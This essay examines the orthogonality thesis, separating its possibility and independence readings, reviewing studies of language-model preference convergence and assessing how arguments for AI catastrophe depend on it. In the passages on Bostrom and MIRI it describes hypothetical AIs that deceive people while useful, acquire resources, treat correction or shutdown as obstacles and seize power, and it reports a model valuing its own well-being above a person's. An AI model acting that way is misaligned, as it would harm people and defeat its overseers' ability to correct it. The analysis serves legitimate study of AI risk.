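*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by the pseudonymous lumpenspace, moves the dispute from single agents to populations of them. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. It argues against "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary dumb goals remain a plausible outcome after realistic training, self-modification and competition. It uses Taylor's arguments, but follows the philosopher Nick Land in predicting that intelligence itself becomes the goal.

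The main argument is that agents that value intelligence and open options for their own sake should outcompete agents that value them only as a means to something narrow. A claw helps an animal in one way of life, whereas intelligence helps in nearly all of them, because it lets an agent adapt to new conditions. The main example is human history. An urge that once led people to explore the next valley now leads them to map radiation from the early universe, so lumpenspace expects a paperclip maximizer's goal to broaden in the same way. However, lumpenspace concedes that people have also kept their sweet tooth.

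Competition could matter because small differences in reinvestment compound. Suppose two agents begin with equal resources, and each doubles whatever it reinvests in every round. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests 95%. After 14 rounds the second agent has about half as much as the first, and after 100 rounds about 0.6% as much. The other 5% could be computing power that the second agent uses to protect its goal, in which case the strong thesis is false. But the agent could also be turning that 5% into paperclips, and it would then fall behind even if wanting paperclips takes no extra thought. So the strong thesis could be true even if lumpenspace is right about which agents win. A patient paperclip maximizer would avoid the loss by making no paperclips until it had no rivals.

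Commenters' main objection to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* was that it attacks a claim the thesis doesn't make. One commenter took both the weak and the strong thesis to be about what constrains someone building a mind from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence. Growing minds, or finding them through competition, is a different process that, in the commenter's view, would obviously favour some goals over others. The commenter was not sure that the strong thesis holds even for a builder, and offered a hard case, the goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is a prime number. This goal is short to state but seems to add a lot of difficulty. It may be one of the goals that Yudkowsky already excludes, since it prescribes how the agent must think.

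Lumpenspace replied that under the strong thesis intelligence and goals are orthogonal, which is what the essay disputes, and objected to limiting the thesis to a universe without competitors. Yudkowsky's wording supports the commenter, because it concerns how difficult it is for an agent to exist and doesn't mention rivals. But the essay's claim that a narrow goal uses up computing power would also apply to a lone agent, so the commenter's objection doesn't defeat the essay's whole argument.

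Another commenter challenged the idea that a reflective AI would abandon its goal after noticing that the goal was an accident of training. People know that their values are an accident of evolution and still care about them. The essay mocks an AI that keeps such a goal as "Godlike means, buglike ends", but an incongruous combination can still be stable. The commenter pointed out that the essay's arguments about selection and computing overhead give an agent no reason to reject a goal merely because of where it came from.

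The strongest objection the essay raises to its own argument is that a narrow goal might need to win only once, because an AI that gained control of everything early enough could suppress its rivals and end the competition. In the calculation above, an agent with a 5% handicap is not far behind after two or three rounds, and in Christiano's single race it loses only about two percentage points. Lumpenspace answers that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate new threats, and adds in the comments that Rome and the British Empire did not escape the pressure to change. But those empires could not copy their rulers' goals exactly into each new generation of officials, and an AI perhaps could. A ruler that needs intelligence to stay in power could also value it only as a means.

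Another commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence, arguing that ants are extremely successful and that small programs that copy themselves quickly and take useful tricks from one another might defeat a few very clever agents. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with people to rule the universe, and that people could easily change ants' surroundings faster than ants can adapt. Even if the commenter is right, quick and simple programs are no more likely than clever ones to spend their time making paperclips.

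### Four claims in dispute

The critics and defenders disagree about less than their language suggests. The table separates the claims, again with sand as the goal.

| Claim | Critics | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence that wants only to count sand is possible. | Lumpenspace accepts it. Taylor doubts it only for some goals. | They assert it, as the weak thesis. |
| Wanting the count adds no difficulty of its own. | Taylor and lumpenspace deny it. | Yudkowsky asserts it, but would tolerate a loss of about 5%. |
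| One AI could exchange this goal for any other at no cost. | Beren denies it. | The thesis doesn't require it. |
| Such a goal would survive training and competition. | Lumpenspace denies it. | Commenters say that the thesis doesn't imply it. |

The two sides directly disagree only about the claim of added difficulty, and even there Taylor often means something different by it. She wants to forecast what superintelligence will be like, and prefers to discuss the strong thesis because correlations between intelligence and values would affect such forecasts. But Yudkowsky's strong thesis could be true even if nearly all superintelligences had similar goals, as long as nothing prevented a competent engineer from building one with different goals.

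Some readers do hold the broader reading that critics attack. One commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* quoted an informal poll, reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that advocates defend the modest claim about possibility and then rely on a claim about likelihood. Lumpenspace makes a similar slip in the other direction. The essay sets out to deny that a reflective AI "should be expected" to keep a narrow goal, but elsewhere Lumpenspace offers to refute the claim that such an AI can keep one.

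Neither side has measured the added difficulty. The essay lists observations that would change its author's mind, such as capable models that keep their exact training targets through large changes in their picture of the world. These would be evidence about trained systems, but not about every possible design. The critics' best candidates for a real added difficulty are the effort of protecting a goal and of reinterpreting it as knowledge grows. To refute the strong thesis, they would need to show that one of these is unavoidable, and that it makes pursuing a goal such as counting sand harder than counting the sand for pay.

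## Possible together or statistically independent

Commenters defending the thesis against lumpenspace said that it is not a claim about which goals are likely, but many readers have taken it as one. On the co-possibility reading, any level of intelligence can exist with any goal, however rare the combination. On the independence reading, knowing an agent's intelligence gives you no information about its goals.

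### A hundred agents

Let I be an agent's intelligence and G its final goal. The co-possibility reading says that for every level i and every goal g that the thesis covers, some possible agent has I = i and G = g. The independence reading is an equation:

P(G = g | I = i) = P(G = g), for every goal g and every level i.

The left side is the share of agents with intelligence i that have goal g, and the right side is the share of all agents that have goal g. If the two are equal for every g and i, learning an agent's intelligence never changes the probability that it has a given goal.

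Consider a population of 100 agents, some of which are humane, meaning that they care about people for their own sake.

| | Humane | Not humane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low intelligence | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| High intelligence | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| All agents | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Every pairing occurs here, so the co-possibility reading is true. The independence reading is false, because 98% of the highly intelligent agents are humane, compared with 74% of all agents. For independence, each row would need 37 humane agents and 13 others. The one highly intelligent agent that is not humane is enough for co-possibility, and would still be enough if it were one in a trillion.

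Goals and intelligence can be statistically independent even when some goal cannot occur together with some level of intelligence. Suppose that no agent of any intelligence could have counting sand as its final goal, and that each intelligence level has 25 humane agents and 25 that want only to calculate pi. The share of sand-counters is then zero at every level and zero overall, so independence holds. This can happen only with a goal that nobody in the population has. If some agents have goal g and some have intelligence i, independence makes the share with both equal to P(G = g) × P(I = i), which is more than zero, so some agents must have both.

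Even if no AI could hold human values, intelligence might still be statistically independent of the goals AIs could hold. Independence also doesn't mean that all goals are equally common. If 49 of every 50 agents at each level of intelligence were humane, knowing an agent's intelligence would not help predict whether it was humane.

### Correlation and convergence

Goals are correlated with intelligence if some measurable feature of them, such as kindness to people, tends to rise or fall as intelligence increases. They converge if more intelligent agents have more similar goals, which are therefore easier to predict. Armstrong's convergence thesis is an extreme case of this.

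The table gives each agent a kindness score from 0 to 100.

| Pattern | Three agents of low intelligence | Three agents of high intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation without convergence | 10, 30, 50 | 40, 60, 80 |
| Convergence without correlation | 10, 50, 90 | 49, 50, 51 |
| Both | 10, 30, 50 | 89, 90, 91 |
| Independence | 10, 50, 90 | 10, 50, 90 |

In the first pattern, highly intelligent agents score 30 points higher on average but differ from one another as much as other agents do. In the second, their average stays at 50 and the correlation is exactly zero, but knowing that an agent is highly intelligent is enough to predict its score to within a point. "Uncorrelated" is therefore a weaker claim than "independent". Anyone who hopes that intelligence will make AIs benevolent needs it to correlate positively with kindness, because dependence alone would also allow intelligent agents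 to converge on a score of 5.

### Independent among which agents?

Whether intelligence and goals are statistically independent depends on which agents one counts and how probable each is. Combining two groups of agents can change the answer, as in this example of two laboratories.

| | High intelligence, humane | High intelligence, not humane | Low intelligence, humane | Low intelligence, not humane |
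|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 36 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Laboratory B | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Both | 38 | 12 | 17 | 33 |

In laboratory A, 90% of the agents are humane at each level of intelligence, and in laboratory B 20% are. Intelligence and goals are therefore independent within each laboratory. Across both laboratories, however, 76% of the highly intelligent agents are humane, compared with 34% of the others. This is because laboratory A, the more careful of the two, built more of the highly intelligent agents, not because intelligence made any agent more humane.

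The thesis doesn't specify a population or a distribution, and the points on Bostrom's graph have no weights. Some goals must be likelier than others, because there are infinitely many goals, and equal probabilities for an infinite list of separate goals would add up to either zero or infinity instead of 1. Two people could therefore agree on exactly which agents are possible and still disagree about whether intelligence is independent of goals.

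### How the two readings became confused

The word "orthogonal" encourages the confusion. In geometry it means perpendicular, and a pair of perpendicular axes lets one plot a point anywhere on a graph without implying that the points are evenly spread. That suits the co-possibility reading. But statisticians also have a geometrical picture of correlation. If two lists of measurements are treated as arrows, after subtracting the average from each list, the correlation coefficient r is the cosine of the angle between them:

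r = cos θ.

Perpendicular arrows have a correlation of zero. If we code high intelligence and humane goals each as 1 when present and 0 otherwise, the correlation r across the 100 agents is about 0.55 and the angle between the arrows is about 57 degrees. The 2022 essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports that the most popular answers on two threads of a statistics website explain "orthogonal" as "not correlated".

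Armstrong's paper contains both readings. Its abstract describes Bostrom's thesis as the idea that the goals and intelligence of artificial agents "are independent of each other", then says the paper will defend a narrower version, about which agents can exist. For AIs that people might build, Armstrong aims to show that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". The words "could have" suggest possibility, and the 2022 essay interprets him as meaning that few pairings are impossible, although it calls a claim about likelihood the more natural reading. In the table of 100 agents, a highly intelligent agent could have either goal, but its intelligence is a very good guide to which one it does have.

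His opening list of scientists has the same ambiguity. Armstrong writes that the examples suggest intelligence does not strongly affect people's ethics, which is a statistical claim. A hand-picked list can show that brilliant people are sometimes vindictive, but not how often. He concludes that there are "no shortcuts" to learning an intelligent agent's goals, although among the 100 agents, guessing goals from intelligence would be right 98% of the time. His practical warning, that designers can't rely on a superintelligence being moral, is easier to defend, because a one-in-fifty chance that it is inhumane would be far too high.

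### The charge of equivocation

The 2022 essay accuses advocates of a "motte and bailey" argument, which means defending an easy claim and then acting as if one had established a bolder one. The easy claim is that almost any goal can go with high intelligence. The bolder claims are that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, and that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship. The essay does not allege deliberate deception. It began after conversations in which people answered doubts about AI risk by paraphrasing Bostrom's sentence about orthogonal axes, as though that image were evidence.

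The essay's evidence includes two small polls, one of which a commenter quoted in the debate about lumpenspace's essay. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents chose "no relationship" or only an extremely weak one, but someone pointed out that they might have meant only that neither intelligence nor goals strictly implies the other. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility, so at most three could have chosen independence. However, a commenter wrote early on under that poll that the statistical claim was clearly false, which probably discouraged people from choosing it. The author guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis took it to mean independence, and the polls don't support a narrower estimate.

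The essay also gives published examples. A paper by David Denkenberger and three co-authors on food supplies after a catastrophe calls an AI's goals "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom. William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* describes a scenario in which a superintelligence's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asks why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of goals.

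These authors do go beyond possibility, but MacAskill and Miles don't clearly assert independence. They claim that few AIs of any kind would have goals like ours, which concerns the overall share of humane agents, not how that share changes with intelligence. This could be true even if intelligence made agents kinder, for example if the share rose only from one in a million to one in a thousand. The essay is right that the co-possibility reading can't establish this claim, but this claim and the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated need separate answers.

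### Education and moral improvement

Computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the best-known objection to the independence reading in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which he wrote while working on safety at OpenAI. He argues that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. On that version, knowledge helps people achieve whatever goals they have, so it would be better to keep people with bad goals ignorant. Aaronson rejects the practical version because he believes education has also improved people's goals, by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. At most he accepts what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

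Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips but denies that this is trivial. He compares it to a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and literature but now cares mostly about heroin. Such people exist, but he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from goals to this degree. To deceive people, a paperclip maximizer would have to learn more moral philosophy than any human, yet never use it to question its own goal.

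His main historical example is the Second World War, which he calls a civilization-scale test of the thesis. He says that most of the Nazis with doctorates were mediocre, whereas the Allies had most of the great scientists because their more moral cause attracted cleverer people. If he is right, intelligence and morality were correlated among scientists of the time. The example is weaker evidence that intelligence improves goals. Many of the scientists he names were Jewish, and the Nazis would have excluded them regardless of their intelligence. His explanation is also that a moral cause attracts intelligent people, much as the careful laboratory in the earlier example built more of the intelligent agents.

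Education also differs from intelligence in Bostrom's sense, because schools teach children what their teachers consider good as well as how to plan and predict. If educated people are kinder, the reason may be those moral lessons rather than their skill at planning. A machine could become a superb planner without such lessons.

The essay *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* opens with Aaronson's remark about education, then quotes Bostrom's sentence about axes as a fair statement of the thesis. One could reply that the remark and the sentence are about different things. A LessWrong commenter on the essay says that Aaronson has mistaken the thesis for a stronger claim, and that it only denies that intelligence and goals must go together. The commenter grants that intelligence and goals are related in GPT-4, because it learned from human text. Another commenter had never imagined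 that academics believed college makes students more ethical, and thought the idea worth testing.

The reply is correct about Bostrom's thesis, which is about possible agents. But it doesn't answer Aaronson, who had already granted that the paperclip maximizer is possible and was objecting to what people infer from that. The first commenter adds that anyone who wants a link between intelligence and good goals has to design it in. That claim also goes beyond possibility, and GPT-4 is an awkward example for it, because much of the link in GPT-4 came from text that people had written for other purposes.

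*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* uses such models to reject the thesis. It argues that training rewards answers that are both factually correct and good by human standards, so language models learn knowledge and values together and will avoid plans like turning the world into paperclips. This reasonably explains why capable chatbots usually give decent answers, and it counts against statistical independence among them, but not against the possibility of a capable system with bad values. Fine-tuning on bad advice was enough to make GPT-4o malicious, though, as Aaronson would expect, someone had to do the fine-tuning.

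### Do models' preferences grow more alike?

Researchers can measure whether the preferences AI models express depend on how capable the models are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. The models had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which outcome they preferred, and the researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders.

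From the answers they estimated how much each model liked each outcome. They assumed that its liking for an outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given number. If a model's averages for falling poverty and the kayak are 1 and 0, and both variances are 0.5, it should choose falling poverty Φ(1) of the time, or about 84%.

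Each model then has a list of 500 averages. Mazeika and colleagues compared each pair of lists by cosine similarity, which treats the lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose three models score falling poverty, a kayak and an asteroid strike, in that order, as (2, 0, −2), (1, 0, −1) and (0, 2, −2). The first two lists have a similarity of 1, because the second model has the same preferences on a smaller scale. The first and third have a similarity of 0.5, because the models give the asteroid strike the same score, but the first scores falling poverty highest and the third scores the kayak highest.

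Similarity between models rose substantially with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and the spread among models with similar scores shrank as scores rose. The researchers call this utility convergence, and it is convergence in the same sense as in the table of kindness scores. More capable models were also more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, although a few capable ones were not. The models' moderate liking for non-coercive power neither rose nor fell with capability. So among these 23 models, capability correlated with some preferences and apparently not with others.

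The models converged, but they did not all become humane. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

Some of the convergence may reflect better measurement. The weaker models' preferences were less confident and more often circular. If two models had identical underlying preferences but random error made up half of the variation in each list, their similarity would be about 0.5. If error made up only 5%, it would be about 0.95. Similarity could therefore rise steeply while the underlying preferences stayed the same. But a model that answers almost at random arguably has no real preferences. In that case, the trend shows preferences forming rather than different goals converging.

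### Doubts about the measured preferences

Forcing a model to choose may make it appear to have preferences it doesn't have. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model can also say it is indifferent. They also gave five leading models 180 opinion questions, changing only the order of the answers or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these trivial changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. Two models might therefore agree because they react alike to a format rather than because they want the same things.

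Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the preferences in another way. They wrote weaker and stronger versions of statements from the same set of outcomes, making 100 "ladders" of seven steps, and had models compare every step with 30 other statements. A model should prefer a better version of an outcome to, say, a kayak at least as often as it prefers a worse version. Rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% for the seven steps would fail the test because the fifth is lower than the fourth.

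Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of sequences passed, although the models chose the better of two steps of a ladder about 97% of the time when they compared them directly. Larger models were not always more coherent. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 only 41.3%. The test is strict, since a dip of two percentage points counts as a failure. Most sequences followed a clear upward trend. The results undermine the claim that more capable models have more coherent values. They do not directly show whether models resemble one another, because two models can have the same incoherent preferences.

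*Utility Engineering*'s basic procedure works on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied it to seven of them, and the fitted utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so it may be possible to predict a model's answers without learning what it would work to bring about.

### Later comparisons between models

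Models also show strong similarities on more realistic questions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit on topics such as careers, money and family. For each request, they had two AI models write possible actions that expressed ten basic human values, such as security, benevolence and power. They then asked ten leading models, five American and five Chinese, to choose between the actions, and counted how often each model favoured each value.

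The ten models' profiles were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair. Among 47 American volunteers, the correlation between two people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the human variation is chance, because each person answered only about 107 questions, while nine of the models answered all 15,000 and the tenth, Grok-4, answered about 1,500. If a person chooses a value 10% of the time, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/107), or about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for a model that answered every question. Still, people differ much more than these models do. The volunteers' average choices had a correlation of 0.99 with the models', so the models resemble a typical person more closely than many individuals do.

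All ten models were highly capable, so the study can't show whether similarity increases with capability. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) includes weaker models and reports a pattern that fits *Utility Engineering*. The most capable models had concentrated, stable values that were much the same across companies, while the values of smaller or less thoroughly aligned models were scattered. The paper attributes the scatter to limited ability and shallower training, and warns against interpreting it as useful diversity. Because ability and alignment training increased together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

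### Why shared training limits the inference

These results are not good evidence that intelligence itself leads minds to the same values, because the models have too much else in common. Companies train them on overlapping collections of text, much of it from the web, and then train them further to be helpful and harmless. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the shared text caused the convergence, while Huang and colleagues credit alignment training. Under either explanation, today's models would resemble the agents from the two laboratories, where a common cause linked intelligence to goals.

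Other studies support each suspicion. *Incoherent Values?* found that GLM-4.5 passed the ladder test 10.1% of the time after only its initial training on text and 79.5% of the time once training was finished, which suggests that later training is responsible for much of the finished model's pass rate. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to score the unfinished model by a different method. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) measured the similarity of models' answers at successive stages of training and found it was already high after the models had learned from example responses, before any training on people's preferences. The paper leaves open whether the examples caused the similarity or only revealed a pattern the models had already learned from the original text.

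Models also increasingly train on web text written by other models, which erases rare kinds of text first, according to work cited in *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of 105 models. Networks can also look alike because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared how 14 networks represent the same 800 problems internally, on a scale where 1 means identical. Networks with random, untrained settings scored 0.864, while trained ones scored only 0.612. That result concerns representations, not values, but it shows that networks can be similar for reasons other than what they have learned.

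Common causes also mean that 23 models provide much less evidence than their number suggests. If every pair of n observations has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) uncorrelated observations. With 23 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 23/12, or about two. Adding hundreds more chatbots trained in the same way would not raise the figure above two.

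To separate the effect of intelligence on a model's values from the effect of training, researchers would need to vary capability and the values in the training text independently. They could train one series of increasingly capable models on text that prizes mercy and another on text that prizes conquest. If the two series' values became more alike as capability increased, that would be evidence that intelligence makes values converge. If each series became more consistently merciful or more consistently warlike, capability would only be making models better at absorbing whatever their text contains. Commercial models can't settle the question, because companies don't sell models trained on values this different.

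The cause may matter less for a forecast about the next few years. If developers keep using similar text and alignment training, their models may continue to resemble one another whatever the cause. But this forecast depends on the training staying similar, whereas a tendency built into intelligence would also apply to a system trained very differently.

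## What arguments for AI catastrophe take from the thesis

Similar training may keep the next few generations of chatbots alike, but the best-known arguments for AI catastrophe concern far more capable machines. Most of these arguments use the orthogonality thesis. Their conclusions range from the claim that nobody should count on a superintelligence's good will to the claim that building one would kill everyone, and the thesis supports some of them better than others.

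### Two conclusions from Bostrom

Bostrom's 2012 paper contains the most cautious argument. With his example of an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi, it has four steps:

1. A superintelligence that wants nothing but more digits of pi is possible.
2. In many situations, such a machine would have instrumental reasons to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself.
3. People's bodies are physical resources, and people might also be threats.
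4. Nobody can therefore take for granted that a superintelligence would leave people unharmed.

Orthogonality supplies step 1 and instrumental convergence supplies step 2. Step 2 applies even to goals that look modest. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there were 32.

Bostrom's premises are modest, and so is his conclusion that we "cannot blithely assume" a superintelligence will have values such as benevolence, humility or scientific curiosity. Good behaviour would not prove that it had them, because a machine whose goal was to compute digits of pi might help people for as long as that brought it more digits, then turn on them when it no longer did.

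Bostrom's 2014 book adds the premise that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over all its rivals and so shape the future of life from Earth. It also reaches a stronger conclusion. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's map of the book's argument, the conclusion is that existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of human civilization, is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence.

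A default outcome is what one should expect if nobody prevents it, and we can infer little about what to expect from the mere possibility of a superintelligence that only wants to calculate pi. Bostrom warns in the 2012 paper that the thesis does not make superintelligences unpredictable, and he gives three ways to predict them. If the designers are competent, the machine will have the goal they wanted. If they copy a human mind, the copy may inherit that person's motives. Any machine will also probably pursue the instrumental goals that serve almost any final goal. Competent design or a well-chosen human model could make harmful goals rare even if the thesis is true.

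Bostrom's one claim about likelihood is that an AI that values only digits of pi would "probably" be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that this would be a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and goals, though not a comforting one. The claim isn't enough to make catastrophe the default, because hardly anyone wants to build a superintelligence that only calculates pi. The relative ease of building in simple goals matters only if builders aim for something better and fail, or don't take enough care.

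### From "may" to "risk"

The most compact version of the argument comes from two philosophers who reject it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce it to two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: People could realistically build a superintelligence, and they would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2: An agent of any intelligence can have any goal, as the orthogonality thesis claims.
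- Conclusion: Superintelligence creates an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon object that the premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which Häggström denies. Even if the word had a single meaning, the argument would have another gap. In explaining how the premises lead to the conclusion, they write that a superintelligence "may have more or less any goal", so there is a risk that its goals will conflict with ours. "May" can mean that something is possible in principle or that there is a real chance of it, and Premise 2 supports only the first claim.

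In one possible world, superintelligences are beyond human control, but the only workable way to build one is to copy and enhance the mind of one kind and sensible person, and the copies reliably keep that person's values. The laws of nature there allow other combinations of intelligence and goals, but nobody will ever make a superintelligence with different goals. Both premises are true in this world, yet its superintelligences threaten nobody, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

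A less exotic example is a fair coin tossed 100 times. The chance that it lands heads every time is about one in 10^30, and nobody would pay for insurance against that. Müller and Cannon observe that catastrophes deserve discussion even when very unlikely, because the damage would be so great. That is a good reason to take a one-in-a-thousand chance seriously, but it doesn't justify treating every possibility as a risk.

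Häggström fills the gap by weakening the conclusion to a claim about risk, which he defines as "a nonzero probability that something will go wrong". He says the argument fails if there are moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and obey, a possibility he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but thinks a rational person should give it a probability strictly between zero and one, so some risk remains.

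Even the Tall Order would not guarantee safety, because objective morality might not favour human survival. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers that the true morality might be to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this morality would have reason to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström's definition makes the argument easier to defend, but a non-zero probability can still be negligible. He insists that he doesn't mean a tiny probability. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at roughly 10%, but bases this estimate on a book-length case rather than on the two premises.

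A simple calculation shows why the premises can't produce such a figure. Let *t* be the probability that the Tall Order is true, and suppose for simplicity that it would make every superintelligence harmless. Let *h* be the probability that a superintelligence has harmful goals if the Tall Order is false. The overall probability of harmful goals is then

(1 − t) × h.

If *t* is 30% and *h* is 50%, the result is 35%. If *h* is instead 0.1%, the result is 0.07%. Someone who went from rejecting the Tall Order outright to thinking it as likely as not would only halve their estimate. The estimates of two people who agree about moral philosophy could differ by a factor of hundreds because they disagree about *h*.

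Häggström also describes intermediate possibilities, which he takes from Armstrong. An AI that revises its goals moves through the space of possible goals and may settle at some point. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it could settle almost anywhere, and the Tall Order that it could settle in only one place. There might instead be a moderate number of stopping points, and developers would have to start the AI where it would drift towards a good one. The proportion of stopping points that are disastrous wouldn't determine the probability of disaster. If nine out of ten were disastrous, but 95% of the AIs that people build started close enough to the good one to end up there, the danger would be only 5%.

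### Arguments that start from training

The title claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires much more than a non-zero probability that AI will have harmful goals. The book's argument for harmful goals rests mainly on how companies make AI. According to the supplement *If Anyone Builds It*, the book's fourth chapter is, in a sense, about how training makes only "complex, weird, and unintended" preferences disproportionately easy to instil. The supplement adds that this point "isn't related to the orthogonality thesis".

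The rest of the case concerns how an AI with such preferences would treat people. The two central points in the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* are that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. An AI that wanted titanium cubes would therefore have no lasting use for human workers or trading partners, and no reason to leave them a share of its resources out of kindness.

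The book uses orthogonality to answer readers who accept that training produces strange preferences but expect a superintelligence to notice that they are strange and replace them. Its fifth chapter tells a story about aliens that evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. The supplement argues that if these aliens became more intelligent, they would not suddenly realize that they should care about something else.

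MIRI's *The Problem* sets out a similar argument in more detail. Its main steps are:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. Superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals persistently, because solving problems over long periods is essentially the same thing.
3. It is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

The chess program Stockfish illustrates step 2. It changes its tactics whenever its opponent interferes, but it always plays to win. MIRI argues that the same persistence would lead a superintelligence to treat attempts to correct its goals or switch it off as obstacles.

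The main support for step 3 is that developers grow neural networks through training and cannot install or verify a particular goal inside them. MIRI compares training with natural selection, which favoured reproduction but gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste once led them to a good diet and now leads them to junk food. Whether training usually works like this is an empirical question, so experiments such as those on installing a character in a language model bear on it directly, while the logical possibility of a sand-counter does not.

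MIRI's argument for catastrophe takes from the orthogonality thesis the claim that "docility and goal agreement don't come for free with high capability levels." If so, we can't count on AIs with the wrong goals to correct themselves as they become more capable. The claim doesn't establish how often training goes wrong. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction without a strong policy response at more than 90%, and nearly all of that confidence has to come from the argument's other claims.

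The version posted on LessWrong, *The problem* (2025), states that "most possible goals an ASI could exhibit would be very bad for us", where ASI is artificial superintelligence. This is a claim about proportions, which the thesis does not imply. It supports a high probability of catastrophe only if developers have little influence over which goal they get. A large majority of bad goals would be alarming if training picked goals almost blindly, but it would hardly matter if training could reliably find the few good ones, just as engineers can build bridges even though most possible arrangements of steel are not bridges.

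### Which reading each conclusion needs

The table shows whether each conclusion follows under four readings of the thesis, assuming the argument's claims about power and loss of control are true. It leaves out claims about training to isolate what orthogonality contributes. The independence column concerns the AIs that people build.

| Conclusion | Logical possibility | Physical possibility | Practical orthogonality | Independence |
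|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2012: nobody can take a superintelligence's good will for granted | Partly, since a law of nature might still ensure it | Partly, since every workable method might still ensure it | Yes | Yes, unless nearly all weaker AIs have good goals |
| Bostrom, 2014: catastrophe is a plausible default outcome | No | No | No | Only if harmful goals are common among weaker AIs |
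| Müller and Cannon's argument with Häggström's definition: the risk is not zero | No | No | Yes, if there is any chance that people will build a harmful one | Only if some weaker AIs have harmful goals |
| Müller and Cannon's argument with a stricter definition: the risk is worth acting on | No | No | No | Only if harmful goals are common enough among weaker AIs |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: if anyone builds it, everyone dies | No | No | No | Only if nearly all weaker AIs have harmful goals |

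Häggström can still conclude that the risk is above zero without practical orthogonality, because he reasons from uncertainty. Someone who isn't sure whether people could build a harmful superintelligence should assign some probability to their doing so. But this probability reflects that person's uncertainty, and proving that such a machine is logically possible would not justify a higher one than that uncertainty does.

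Independence is the only reading that concerns likelihood, but an argument for catastrophe that relies on it must also show how often weaker AIs have harmful goals. Independence implies that superintelligences would have them equally often. If 999 of every 1,000 weaker AIs had harmless goals, so would 999 of every 1,000 superintelligences. In that case, the boldest reading of the thesis would be fairly reassuring, and anyone arguing that catastrophe is likely would have to reject it.

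### One factor in a product

Splitting the risk into parts and multiplying their probabilities makes it easier to see the gap between a goal being possible and the risk being serious. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened.

| Event | Invented probability | What could justify a figure |
|---|---|---|
| People build a superintelligence | 50% | Forecasts of AI progress |
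| It has final goals that leave no room for people's welfare | *g* | Evidence about how training shapes goals |
| It tries to gain power at people's expense | 80% | Instrumental convergence |
| People fail to stop it | 50% | Evidence about whether control would fail |

The probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × *g* × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2 × *g*. The thesis implies at most that *g* is not zero. On the logical reading, it implies only that logic does not require *g* to be zero.

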